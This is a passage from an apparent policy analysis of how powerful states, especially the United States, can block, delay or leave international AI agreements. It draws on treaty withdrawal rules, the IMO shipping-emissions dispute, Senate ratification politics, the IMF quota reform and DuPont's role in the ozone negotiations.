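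If leaving also brought sanctions or lost trade that the leading state disliked as much as two more points, the majority could set the rule at 8. The leading state would also accept a stricter rule if it feared that a rival, China or the United States, would respond to its exit by dropping its own limits.

Parties to a treaty without a withdrawal clause ordinarily have no right to leave it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows exceptions, such as an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change for an AI treaty would be a non-member gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. If no non-member had such a chance, he would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because governments have disputed past withdrawals.

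Omitting the withdrawal clause might make withdrawal illegal without preventing it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many governments don't recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps AI training, based on the time it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a facility for them. The members would then need to be free of the limit early enough to stay ahead.

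Finke assumes that a run at the limit would take roughly one large American data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months. If the outsider built as quickly, a member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to exceed the limit just as the outsider's data centre was ready. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, of which only about 28% had notice periods this short or shorter.

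The calculation allows no time for discovering the building site. If construction takes *b* months and intelligence agencies need *d* months to detect it and persuade their government to act, the longest notice period that still works is *b* − *d*. With four months of construction and two months to react, that is two months. If construction took 12 months, the notice period could be ten months.

The gap between the leading countries provides another test. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, an estimate that predates the models released since the summer of 2026. Suppose a rival at China's level is free to train while the United States waits out its notice. In the worst case, the American side makes no progress and the rival advances at the normal pace of the frontier:

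| Notice | Example | What remains of a seven-month lead | Growth in the tasks that frontier agents can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | New START | 4 months | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | 3 months | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty | 1 month | 1.8 to 2.8 times |
| 12 months | MIRI's draft | None; the rival leads by 5 months | 3.3 to 8 times |

The last column uses the UN panel's doubling times of four to seven months. By this test, four months is short enough for the leader to keep a little under half its lead, and a year is far too long. But the seven-month gap comes from a period without a cap. If both countries trained up to the same limit for several years, the gap could be much smaller, and the leader might lose it even in four months.

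Finke's scenario also has a member reacting to an outsider. If the United States were the one that wanted to end the cap, four months' notice would hardly restrain it. A cap on training doesn't forbid construction, so an American developer could build data centres during the notice period and start a larger run on the day it ended. China would have four months' warning but would still be behind. A leading state therefore has good reason to ask for a short notice period, while the other parties have good reason to insist on a long one or on limits that also cover data centres.

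### Threatening others: the shipping emissions framework

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates it, has drafted a Net-Zero Framework that would set falling limits on the emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Formal adoption was due that October.

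The United States had walked out of the April meeting, urged other governments to reconsider and warned of "reciprocal measures", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). The walkout didn't stop the framework's approval. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, issued on 12 August, four cabinet secretaries opposed what they called a global carbon tax and wrote that the United States would accept no environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it.

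On 10 October the State Department threatened to retaliate against any country that voted for the Net-Zero Framework, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. It was considering visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports, among other measures. Trump attacked the "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" online the day before the vote, and American officials also threatened tariffs, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

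On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Many of the 57 states that voted for it had not previously taken a position, according to The Maritime Executive.

An adjournment needs only a simple majority, while adopting the framework would have needed two-thirds of the parties present and voting. If the 106 states that voted for or against the delay had voted on the framework itself, 36 could have blocked it, but the adjournment meant that opponents didn't have to find out whether they had that many votes. It also suited governments that were afraid of the United States but didn't want to reject a measure they had supported.

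This case is better evidence of a de facto veto than most, because the April vote shows what other governments wanted before the threats became specific. Only 49 governments opposed the delay, 14 fewer than had approved the draft. Still, the United States had help from countries with their own reasons to support a delay. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates sell oil, Liberia has one of the world's largest ship registries, and Cyprus, Greece and Malta threatened to break ranks with the rest of the EU.

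After the adjournment, the Trump administration tried to get the framework abandoned. The State Department said in a cable that the United States would "not tolerate" a fund that spent carbon revenue on cutting shipping emissions, according to E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax*. On 16 March 2026, the US delegation formally asked the IMO to stop considering the framework (National Law Review, *IMO Net-Zero Framework*, 2026).

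At the committee's spring meeting, which ended on 1 May, delegates kept the framework as the main negotiating text but let countries submit alternatives. The State Department presented this as a victory and a sign that support was eroding, while other delegations stressed that the framework was still the basis for talks (Schuler, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*, 2026). Both accounts were partly right. By September, observers estimated that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for charging ships and rewarding cleaner ones (The Maritime Executive, *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided*, 2026).

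Even so, the committee never held the postponed vote. It had reserved 4 December for adoption, but on 30 November it extended its regular meeting through that day, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported. A working group had just finished without agreeing on a text, and several delegations now argued that compulsory payments fell outside the relevant part of the shipping convention.

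The committee instead approved an outline for a new text, which replaces two sets of emissions limits with a single set that splits in two at some later date. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text also lets companies meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping instead of paying into a common fund, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The rules would start in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that talks in April 2027 will deal with the new text, not the framework approved two years earlier.

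If two-thirds of states did back a charge, they may have had the votes to adopt one. But the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines, certification and verification. Under tacit acceptance, enough objections, counted by parties or by tonnage, could still have stopped the rules after adoption.

The draft had also left open a harder procedure, explicit acceptance. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) explains that the rules would then take effect only after two-thirds of the parties, with half the world's merchant tonnage, had actively accepted them. Governments could therefore have blocked the rules by doing nothing. The United States has a small merchant fleet, but by 2026 its partners included Liberia and Panama, whose registries give them great weight in any count by tonnage.

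The United States has delayed the rules by at least two years and helped weaken the text without holding a blocking share of its own. It has not got everything it wanted, since it proposed a voluntary reward scheme and the outline still contains emissions targets.

### Rules on development and rules on market access

Whether these methods would work against an AI agreement depends on where the restricted activity takes place. A development rule limits what a developer may build, for example by capping training runs. A market-access rule sets conditions for selling or using AI in a country, such as safety tests before release.

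A development rule needs the cooperation of the government where the developer trains its models, because only that government can readily inspect the site and punish a violation. As in the case of the forty states, a cap on training wouldn't cover American runs if the United States stayed out. The United States would have a stronger position than it had over the seabed. Other countries needed American money and technology for their seabed system, but they could eventually run a smaller one without them. Under a training cap, they would need the United States to restrain its own companies, which no other country could do in its place.

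Market-access rules don't need the leading state's consent. The EU's AI Act covers developers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act is an EU law, not a treaty, so the United States has nothing to ratify or withdraw from. An American developer can avoid the rules only by staying out of the European market.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, 40 of it in countries that require safety tests, and the tests cost it 5. It will do the tests, because leaving those markets would cost it 40. Suppose the same countries instead ban the sale of any model trained above a cap, and a model below the cap earns only half as much. The developer can train a large model for the remaining markets, where it still earns 60, and earn 20 from a smaller model in the countries with the ban. It loses 20 a year but keeps doing the training that the ban was meant to prevent.

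A stricter ban could exclude the whole company if it trained any model above the cap. The developer would then earn 60 by continuing to train larger models and 50 by using only small models everywhere, so it would still continue. If the small model earned 70% as much as the large one, the developer would earn 70 by complying, so it would comply. Market pressure can therefore limit what a company develops at home, but only if the regulated markets are large and the smaller model is nearly as profitable. Regulators would also need to know what the company trains, and the pressure wouldn't affect a model that a government or a company kept for its own use.

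In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a different use of market access. They doubt that arms control can work for AI, because military and civilian systems are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join partly to avoid losing access to profitable markets. But leading states would have to set and enforce the standards, which would give a state such as the United States considerable power to stay out or to demand changes.

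The same division applies to withdrawal. If the United States left a training cap, American developers could start larger runs as soon as the exit took effect. If it left an agreement on safety tests, they would be free of the requirement at home but would still have to do the tests for any member country where they wanted to sell.

Threats can work against either kind of rule because they target other governments. They work especially well on international votes because the votes are public and a threat can sway small states that gain little from the rule. The United States could again threaten tariffs and visa restrictions, and in AI it could also threaten to restrict access to advanced chips and models. A small country that buys these from American companies would have a strong reason to support a delay.

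Rules that a large market has already adopted are harder to overturn. The EU and Britain already had shipping rules similar to the Net-Zero Framework, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, and those rules remained in place after the American campaign against the global version. The EU can retaliate against tariffs in a way that most IMO members can't. Threats might still persuade it to delay or soften a rule, but the shipping vote is weak evidence of how it would respond to pressure over its own laws.

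### What blocking costs the state that does it

A state that stays out of an agreement loses influence over rules that others write. The United States was a provisional member of the Seabed Authority until 1998 and has since attended only as an observer. It can't use the seat or the veto that other countries created for it in 1994, while China, a member, can block mining regulations it dislikes. If the United States stayed out of an agreement on AI safety tests, other governments would likewise decide what American companies had to prove before selling abroad.

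A state that blocks an agreement can also hurt its own companies. The Law of the Sea Convention forbids its parties to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Authority's system. That could cause problems for The Metals Company, which, according to PJ Media, is considering existing processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States. In shipping, the October 2025 draft described the framework as the only global measure of its kind, meant to avoid a patchwork of national and regional rules. Opponents have so far blocked the framework, and ships calling at European ports still have to follow European rules.

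Other states may also retaliate. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The damage was limited, since START II had never entered into force and the American and Russian presidents had signed a new arms treaty three weeks earlier. In 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them. Russia might have built some of them anyway, but the episode suggests that a state can face consequences long after it decides to leave. After the December 2026 shipping talks, Tuvalu's transport minister spoke of taking the dispute to the International Court of Justice, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, although a small island state can do little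 to punish the United States.

A rival can also take advantage when a leading state blocks an agreement. In the September shipping talks, China's proposal for a version of the charge that included reward payments reportedly received broad support, while the United States and its partners were still trying to remove key parts of the framework. In AI, China already has its own organisation in Shanghai that other governments can join, and technical standards written there could become conditions for selling in its members' markets. That would affect American companies with customers in those countries, but it would matter much less to a US government whose main aim was to keep its training runs free of limits, because the standards could not stop training runs in the United States.

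## How domestic approval strengthens or weakens a state's veto

A government that wants to join, block or leave an agreement usually needs support at home. The United States stayed out of the revised Law of the Sea Convention against President Clinton's wishes, because the Senate never voted on it. Domestic disagreement can therefore produce a veto that a leading state's government never chose to use. It can also prevent the government from using a veto when it wants to, if officials can't agree to object before a deadline. Which happens depends largely on the treaty's rule for states that do nothing.

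### Negotiating abroad and at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international talks as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other and each also bargains at home with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support it needs. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to approve a deal or carry it out. A trade union that can wreck an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate therefore takes part in ratification, even without a formal vote.

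A country's win-set is the set of international deals that would gain the necessary approval at home. Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a government with a large win-set is easier to pressure into concessions, because the other side knows how much it could accept.

Suppose an AI treaty will lapse to 0 on the strictness scale unless the parties renew it. The American president prefers 3 and would accept anything up to 6. A foreign government prefers 8 and makes the final offer. If the deal also needs Senate approval, the outcome depends on the pivotal senator, whose vote would complete the required majority.

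| What the pivotal senator wants | Deals the United States can accept | Result | Distance from the president's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Senate vote needed | Between 0 and 6 | Just under 6 | Almost 3 |
| 2 | Between 0 and 4 | Just under 4 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Just under 2 | Just over 1 |
| 0 | None | The treaty lapses to 0 | 3 |

A mildly reluctant Senate helps the president because the foreign government has to lower its offer from almost 6 to almost 4. If the pivotal senator wants no rule at all, the treaty lapses, an outcome about as far from the president's ideal as the deal he would have got with no Senate.

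Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a negotiator can gain by limiting his own options. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

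Congress can do the same for an American president. Schelling imagines an administration that negotiates under a law fixing its position, when Congress won't meet again in time to change the law. Other governments then know that pressing the administration further is useless. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, according to Putnam, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable.

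Schelling also describes the tactic's weaknesses. It works only if the other side sees the constraint and believes in it. If both sides commit themselves to incompatible positions, the talks fail. The seller can also offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. In a treaty negotiation, that would mean approaching the senators.

Requiring domestic approval adds veto players, and Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) showed that adding a veto player can never make change easier. For the United States to accept a treaty amendment, the president and two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, and both houses must often pass a law to carry it out.

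If these arguments are right, division at home usually protects the existing rule. That helps a leading state that likes the rule, or one that expects better algorithms to make a training cap less restrictive without an amendment. But it hurts a leading state that wants a formal change. If an American president wanted to raise a cap, 34 senators who preferred the old one could block the change.

China has fewer visible constraints of this kind. The Standing Committee of its legislature decides whether to ratify important treaties, but it follows the Communist Party's leadership. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't credibly claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) points out that even dictators often need the support of the army or a ruling party. Those groups may limit what Beijing can accept,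 but they give its negotiators less leverage, because foreign governments can't easily check what the groups would refuse.

### When doing nothing blocks a change

Under the Council of Europe's rule for AI amendments, and most other rules that require ratification, a state's failure to respond counts as a refusal. When a change needs the U.S. Senate's consent, the president submits it, two-thirds of the senators present must approve it, and the president then ratifies it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. Opponents may not need a vote, because Senate leaders can leave a treaty off the schedule for years.

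A US president can also block an agreement that has broad domestic support. In 1919, by Putnam's account, perhaps 80% of senators and of the public would have supported the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Wilson refused the reservations, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing," and the United States never joined the treaty.

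Under tacit acceptance, a change binds a state unless it objects in time, so silence counts as acceptance rather than refusal. In the United States, the executive branch lodges the objection, and the Senate has no vote on it. Senators who dislike the change can press the president to object, but they cannot lodge the objection themselves, whether they number 34 or 60. Disagreements among the State Department, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the White House therefore matter more than disagreements in Congress.

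Suppose three agencies must all agree before the government can send any formal reply, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a change. If they decide independently, all three will favour it one time in eight and all three will oppose it one time in eight, so the government will send no reply three-quarters of the time.

| Who must agree on a reply | Chance of blocking if silence means no | Chance of blocking if silence means yes |
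|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker | 50% | 50% |
| Three agencies | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Five agencies | 97% | 3% |

The agencies hold the same views in both columns, but their disagreement makes a veto much more likely under one rule and much less likely under the other.

Real agencies don't decide independently, and a president can overrule them. Many technical changes never reach the president, so the example fits them fairly well. A lower cap on AI training almost certainly would reach him, and he could order an objection even if half his government wanted the change. The effect should therefore be strongest for minor updates, such as changes to how inspectors count chips, although a series of these could matter a great deal.

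Other procedures also give a result when a government can't decide:

| Decision | If a divided government does nothing | Effect of division |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment that needs the state's ratification | The old rule stays | Strengthens the veto |
| Change by tacit acceptance | The new rule binds the state | Weakens the veto |
| Text adopted by consensus | The text passes | Weakens the veto |
| Treaty that needs renewing | The treaty lapses | Helps those who want no rule |
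| Withdrawal | The state stays in the treaty | Weakens the threat to leave |

The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants lets a government declare, when it joins, that additions to the lists of restricted chemicals will bind it only if it ratifies them. China and India both made this declaration, so an addition doesn't bind them if they take no action, whereas most other parties are bound unless they object. If an AI treaty offered the same choice, the Senate could make the declaration a condition of its consent, and 34 senators could then block later changes to the annexes too.

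American courts may add another obstacle. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which limited exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not law that American courts could enforce. The judges worried that enforcing it would let an international body make domestic law without Congress. A lower training cap adopted by tacit acceptance could therefore bind the United States internationally but leave American developers free to ignore it, unless Congress had told regulators to enforce each new limit.

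### How other governments can use a split

Putnam developed his theory from the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised to try to reach 7% growth, and President Carter agreed to end price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. Putnam argues that, without the deal, probably none of the three governments would have acted as it did. But the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding.

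Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany privately favoured the stimulus but posed as reluctant throughout. In Japan, an official at the finance ministry, which had opposed the policy, attributed the result to "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics". American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder over oil imports. Political scientists call such an alliance between parts of different governments a transgovernmental coalition. It weakens a veto because the foreign government only has to help one side win an existing argument within the state, rather than persuade the whole state.

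A split can also widen a country's win-set. In an example of Putnam's, a country could accept deal A, deal B or no deal. Suppose A is an agreement on safety tests for AI and B is a cap on training:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Safety tests | No deal | Training cap |
| 45% | Training cap | No deal | Safety tests |
| 10% | Training cap | Safety tests | No deal |

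Either deal would beat no deal by 55% to 45%, so foreign negotiators can choose between them. If 90% instead shared the first group's ranking, only the safety tests could pass. Putnam concludes that a divided government may find it easier to reach a deal than one firmly committed to a single policy.

That conclusion depends on his assumption that a simple majority can ratify a deal. If ratification takes two-thirds, 55% isn't enough and neither deal can pass. The US Senate needs two-thirds to approve a treaty, so the same split could leave foreign governments with no deal that it would approve.

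Foreign governments can try to win the votes an agreement lacks. Putnam argues that concessions should go to the undecided, since benefits for committed supporters or opponents won't change any votes. Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the debate over the Panama Canal treaty. Another government could offer factories or export orders that matter to particular US states. But Mansfield and colleagues note that negotiators can't pay out more than they gain from the agreement, and each extra opponent with a veto may need to be paid.

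Pressure from abroad can also backfire. Putnam thinks this is more likely when the public sees the source as an adversary, so Chinese lobbying for a training cap might well turn votes in Washington against the cap. Governments also tend to misread each other's politics, and they gain little from a split in another country that they don't notice. At Bonn, for example, most of the American officials didn't understand Schmidt's political strategy.

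Domestic division can also weaken a threat if other governments doubt that the divided state would carry it out. Suppose the members of an AI treaty can tighten it by majority vote and want a strictness of 8, but the United States says it will leave over anything above 6. If it leaves, the others consider the remaining treaty equivalent to a strictness of 0. A rule of 6 puts them two points from their ideal. A rule of 8 gives them their ideal if the United States stays, but puts them eight points away if it leaves. They should risk the 8 only if they think the chance of an American exit is below 25%, so the threat could hold the rule to 6 even if most governments expect it to be a bluff.

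### Ways around the Senate

The effect of domestic approval on the American veto depends largely on who must approve an agreement. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty. But presidents have made more than nine in ten of the country's international agreements since the Second World War as executive agreements, which don't need that vote and can still bind the United States under international law.

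Some executive agreements rest on an ordinary law, which needs only simple majorities in both houses of Congress. The North American Free Trade Agreement won Senate approval this way in 1993 by 61 votes to 38. As a treaty, it would have failed because it would have needed 66 of those 99 votes. This route isn't always easier, because the House of Representatives can also block the agreement.

For other agreements, the president relies on his own constitutional powers or on laws already in force. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a vote in Congress. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators had insisted on weaker wording, under which rich countries "should" rather than "shall" set economy-wide emissions targets, because a new legal duty to cut emissions might have required the Senate's consent.

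A president could probably set up an AI incident channel with China on his own authority. A cap on training would be harder, because an agreement between governments doesn't by itself give American officials the power to stop a private company's training run. Unless an existing law gave them that power, the president would need Congress to pass one, and if Congress refused, it would block the cap as surely as 34 senators voting against a treaty.

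Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a government breaks a promise because it can't get the necessary approval at home. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule that inflated the duties on certain imports, but Congress refused. In response, a 1974 law guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote, which reassured other governments that Congress wouldn't rewrite a finished deal. Congress could guarantee the same kind of vote on amendments to AI agreements. It could then no longer block a change by never scheduling a vote, but the change would still need majority support.

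The Senate's role in later changes also depends on what it approved at the start. It consented to the Montreal Protocol with the adjustment procedure already in it, so tighter limits on listed chemicals don't require another vote, but the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons needed one. The first Trump administration never submitted the amendment to the Senate. The Biden administration did in 2021, and senators approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than it needed. Approval took almost six years even though American chemical companies supported the amendment. A leading state's legislature has good reason to examine an AI treaty's annex procedure closely before approving the treaty, since this may be its last chance to vote on how strict the treaty becomes.

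Leaving a treaty takes much less domestic agreement than joining one. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether the president had that power. President George W. Bush also withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on his own authority. Withdrawal requires action, so a divided cabinet might fail to carry it out, but a determined president can withdraw without a united Congress.

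Congress has begun to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has ruled on the law. A similar clause for an AI treaty would make an American threat to leave less believable. It might also make other governments more willing to sign, because they have watched the United States leave the Paris agreement in 2020, return in 2021 and leave again in January 2026.

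### The IMF reform that waited for Congress

The International Monetary Fund provides the clearest example of a veto that a government didn't want. A member's quota determines its financial contribution and most of its votes. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package that would double total quotas, to about $660 billion, and shift more than 6% of them to developing and under-represented countries. China would have the third-largest quota. Members would also elect the whole executive board, ending the right of the five largest members to appoint their own directors, and the richer European countries promised to give up two seats.

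The Obama administration helped negotiate the package and supported it throughout. The United States would give up very little. Its voting share would fall from about 16.7% to 16.5%, still enough to block an amendment, and most of its larger quota would come from money it had already committed to an IMF credit line. But American law requires Congress to authorise both a larger quota and an amendment to the IMF's charter, so it could hold up the whole package.

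IMF members hoped to finish approving the reform by October 2012. Some members of the US Congress objected to the risk to taxpayers or to IMF loans for European countries. In March 2014, Senate leaders put the reform into an aid bill for Ukraine, but removed it when House Republicans resisted. Some of those Republicans reportedly wanted a delay to unrelated tax rules on political non-profit groups in exchange. Congress approved the reform in December 2015 as part of a large spending law, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016.

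The delay fits Tsebelis's prediction, because the old quotas stayed in force while Congress did nothing. It supports Schelling's argument only modestly. Congress used the 2015 law to press for the end of a rule that had allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful finances, and the IMF repealed that rule the next month. But this was a small concession after five years of obstruction, and the other governments never rewrote the main terms to win Congress over.

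While Congress was blocking a larger share for China in the IMF, other members looked for alternatives. In 2012, they pledged more than $450 billion in temporary loans to the IMF, and the United States contributed nothing. In 2014, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed on a $100 billion reserve fund of their own. China was also setting up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It might have done so anyway, but Congress's obstruction made it harder for American officials to argue that China should work through the existing institutions.

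The IMF case is good evidence that a legislature can block a change its government wants, even when the country would lose little from the change. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the reform didn't require any American industry to stop doing something profitable. A training cap would face better-organised opposition, and possibly a hostile president. Delay would also do more damage, because a fixed training cap would allow more capable models each year as algorithms improved, whereas the old IMF quotas were the same in 2015 as in 2010.

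### Do more veto players mean fewer agreements?

Mansfield and colleagues tested whether domestic vetoes usually hinder international agreements, using data on preferential trade agreements for 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. In these agreements, countries give each other better access to their markets.

In one model, two leaders negotiate a trade policy and a domestic veto player accepts or rejects it. If the veto player is more protectionist than its own leader, some deals that both leaders want become impossible. If it favours freer trade than its leader does, it changes nothing, because the leader is already harder to satisfy.

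Countries with more veto players may also have veto players with different views, so Mansfield and colleagues ran a simulation. They created 500 imaginary countries, each with one to six veto players including its leader, and gave each player a random policy preference between 0 and 1. For each of the 124,750 possible pairs of countries, they drew a random existing policy. Two countries cooperated only if that policy lay outside the combined range of their veto players' preferences, so that every player wanted to move it in the same direction.

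Under that rule, a pair of countries with *n* veto players in total cooperates only if the existing policy is the lowest or highest of *n* + 1 random points. The chance of that is 2/(*n* + 1).

| Veto players in the two countries together | Chance of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 15% |

The first additional veto players reduce the chance of agreement the most. A third cuts it by 17 percentage points, while a twelfth cuts it by only about one. These figures are based on random preferences, so they can't predict how often real governments agree.

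Mansfield and colleagues estimated the odds that two countries would enter a trade agreement in the following year. They allowed for each country's type of government and the size and growth of its economy, and for the trade, distance, alliances, disputes and colonial ties between the two. Countries with more veto players were less likely to sign, and the difference was statistically significant. This means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

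The finding supports the prediction for rules that count silence as rejection, since a trade agreement needs explicit approval. But the study measures only whether countries join an agreement, not how they later amend it. A government already inside a treaty may have more to lose from a deadlock than one still deciding whether to join. Trade also differs from frontier AI in who benefits from a deal. Tariff cuts hurt some industries and help others, so a leader can often find domestic winners to support an agreement, whereas the main benefit of a training cap would be a lower risk of disaster, spread over everyone.

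Trade agreements are common despite domestic vetoes. Mansfield and Milner (2010), in *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, report that nearly 300 were in force by 2006, covering about half of world trade. A country with many veto players also doesn't necessarily adapt badly once it has made a commitment. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* questions the usual assumption in veto-player theory that countries must choose between keeping commitments and adjusting them. An AI treaty would need members that could both keep their commitments and adjust them.

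The trade data can't test the opposite prediction, that domestic division weakens a veto when silence counts as consent. Shipping rules would be a better test, because governments have had decades of deadlines for objecting to technical changes. If the prediction is right, governments whose agencies disagree should object less often than united governments that dislike the same changes just as much.

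## What private firms can block or make possible

American chemical companies supported the 2016 ozone amendment, but the Senate still took almost six years to approve it. Companies have no vote in the Senate or at a treaty conference, so they can't force a change through or formally stop one. But governments often depend on them to find out whether a rule is workable, and then to carry it out. Companies also spend money on lobbying and elections, and they can follow a foreign rule that their own government opposes.

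In the ozone negotiations, industry first fought international limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and later helped to tighten them. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and the American company DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's supply.

### Why DuPont came to support limits

Two American chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont helped pay for research into the theory and asked Congress to wait for the results. In 1975 a company spokesman warned that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

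The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. European companies went on making them, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider controls in 1980, DuPont and other companies formed a lobby group to oppose them. New studies soon predicted less ozone loss, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add regulation. The proposal stalled, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

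In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, two DuPont scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont announced it supported an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels, but said scientists couldn't specify a safe rate of growth. It also said companies could sell substitutes in volume within about five years if regulation or the market gave them a reason to. This estimate from the largest producer made it much harder to argue that controls were impractical.

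DuPont also had a commercial reason to change its position. CFCs had become a low-margin business. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and to attract fewer competitors because they were hard to make. But customers had no reason to switch while cheap CFCs were available. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont needed governments to create the new market. DuPont could also bear the risk, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue in 1987, according to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

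A made-up example helps separate this motive from the fear of domestic regulation. Suppose a company earns 10 a year from an old product. A ban in its home country alone would cut that to 4, because foreign rivals would keep selling. Under a worldwide ban, it would earn 8 from substitutes. If the company's support decides whether the worldwide ban passes, it should support the ban when it thinks the chance of a domestic ban is above one-third. If substitutes would earn it 12, it should support the worldwide ban even with no threat of a domestic one. If they would earn it only 3, it should never support the worldwide ban.

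DuPont had both motives, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. It also supported weaker measures than governments eventually agreed to. In September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production, a DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty did not need to impose cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

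The State Department and the EPA wanted to freeze CFC production, then cut it by 20% and later by another 30%. The Interior Department opposed the second cut, and officials in several other departments and the White House budget office had doubts about the whole policy. The National Security Archive (2024), which has published many of the internal papers, notes that the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union also opposed the second cut. If Washington had given up the second cut, the treaty would probably not have included it.

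Secretary of State George Shultz cited what companies had told the government to counter the opponents. In a letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese dated 1 June 1987 (U.S. Department of State, 1987), he wrote that American industry now officially supported at least a global freeze. Contacts with companies suggested that they could make a 20% cut with existing products and processes. The other 30% would require substitutes, which companies would have eight to twelve years to develop. Shultz added that the worst outcome for industry would be controls that applied only in the United States, which a court or Congress might impose if the talks failed.

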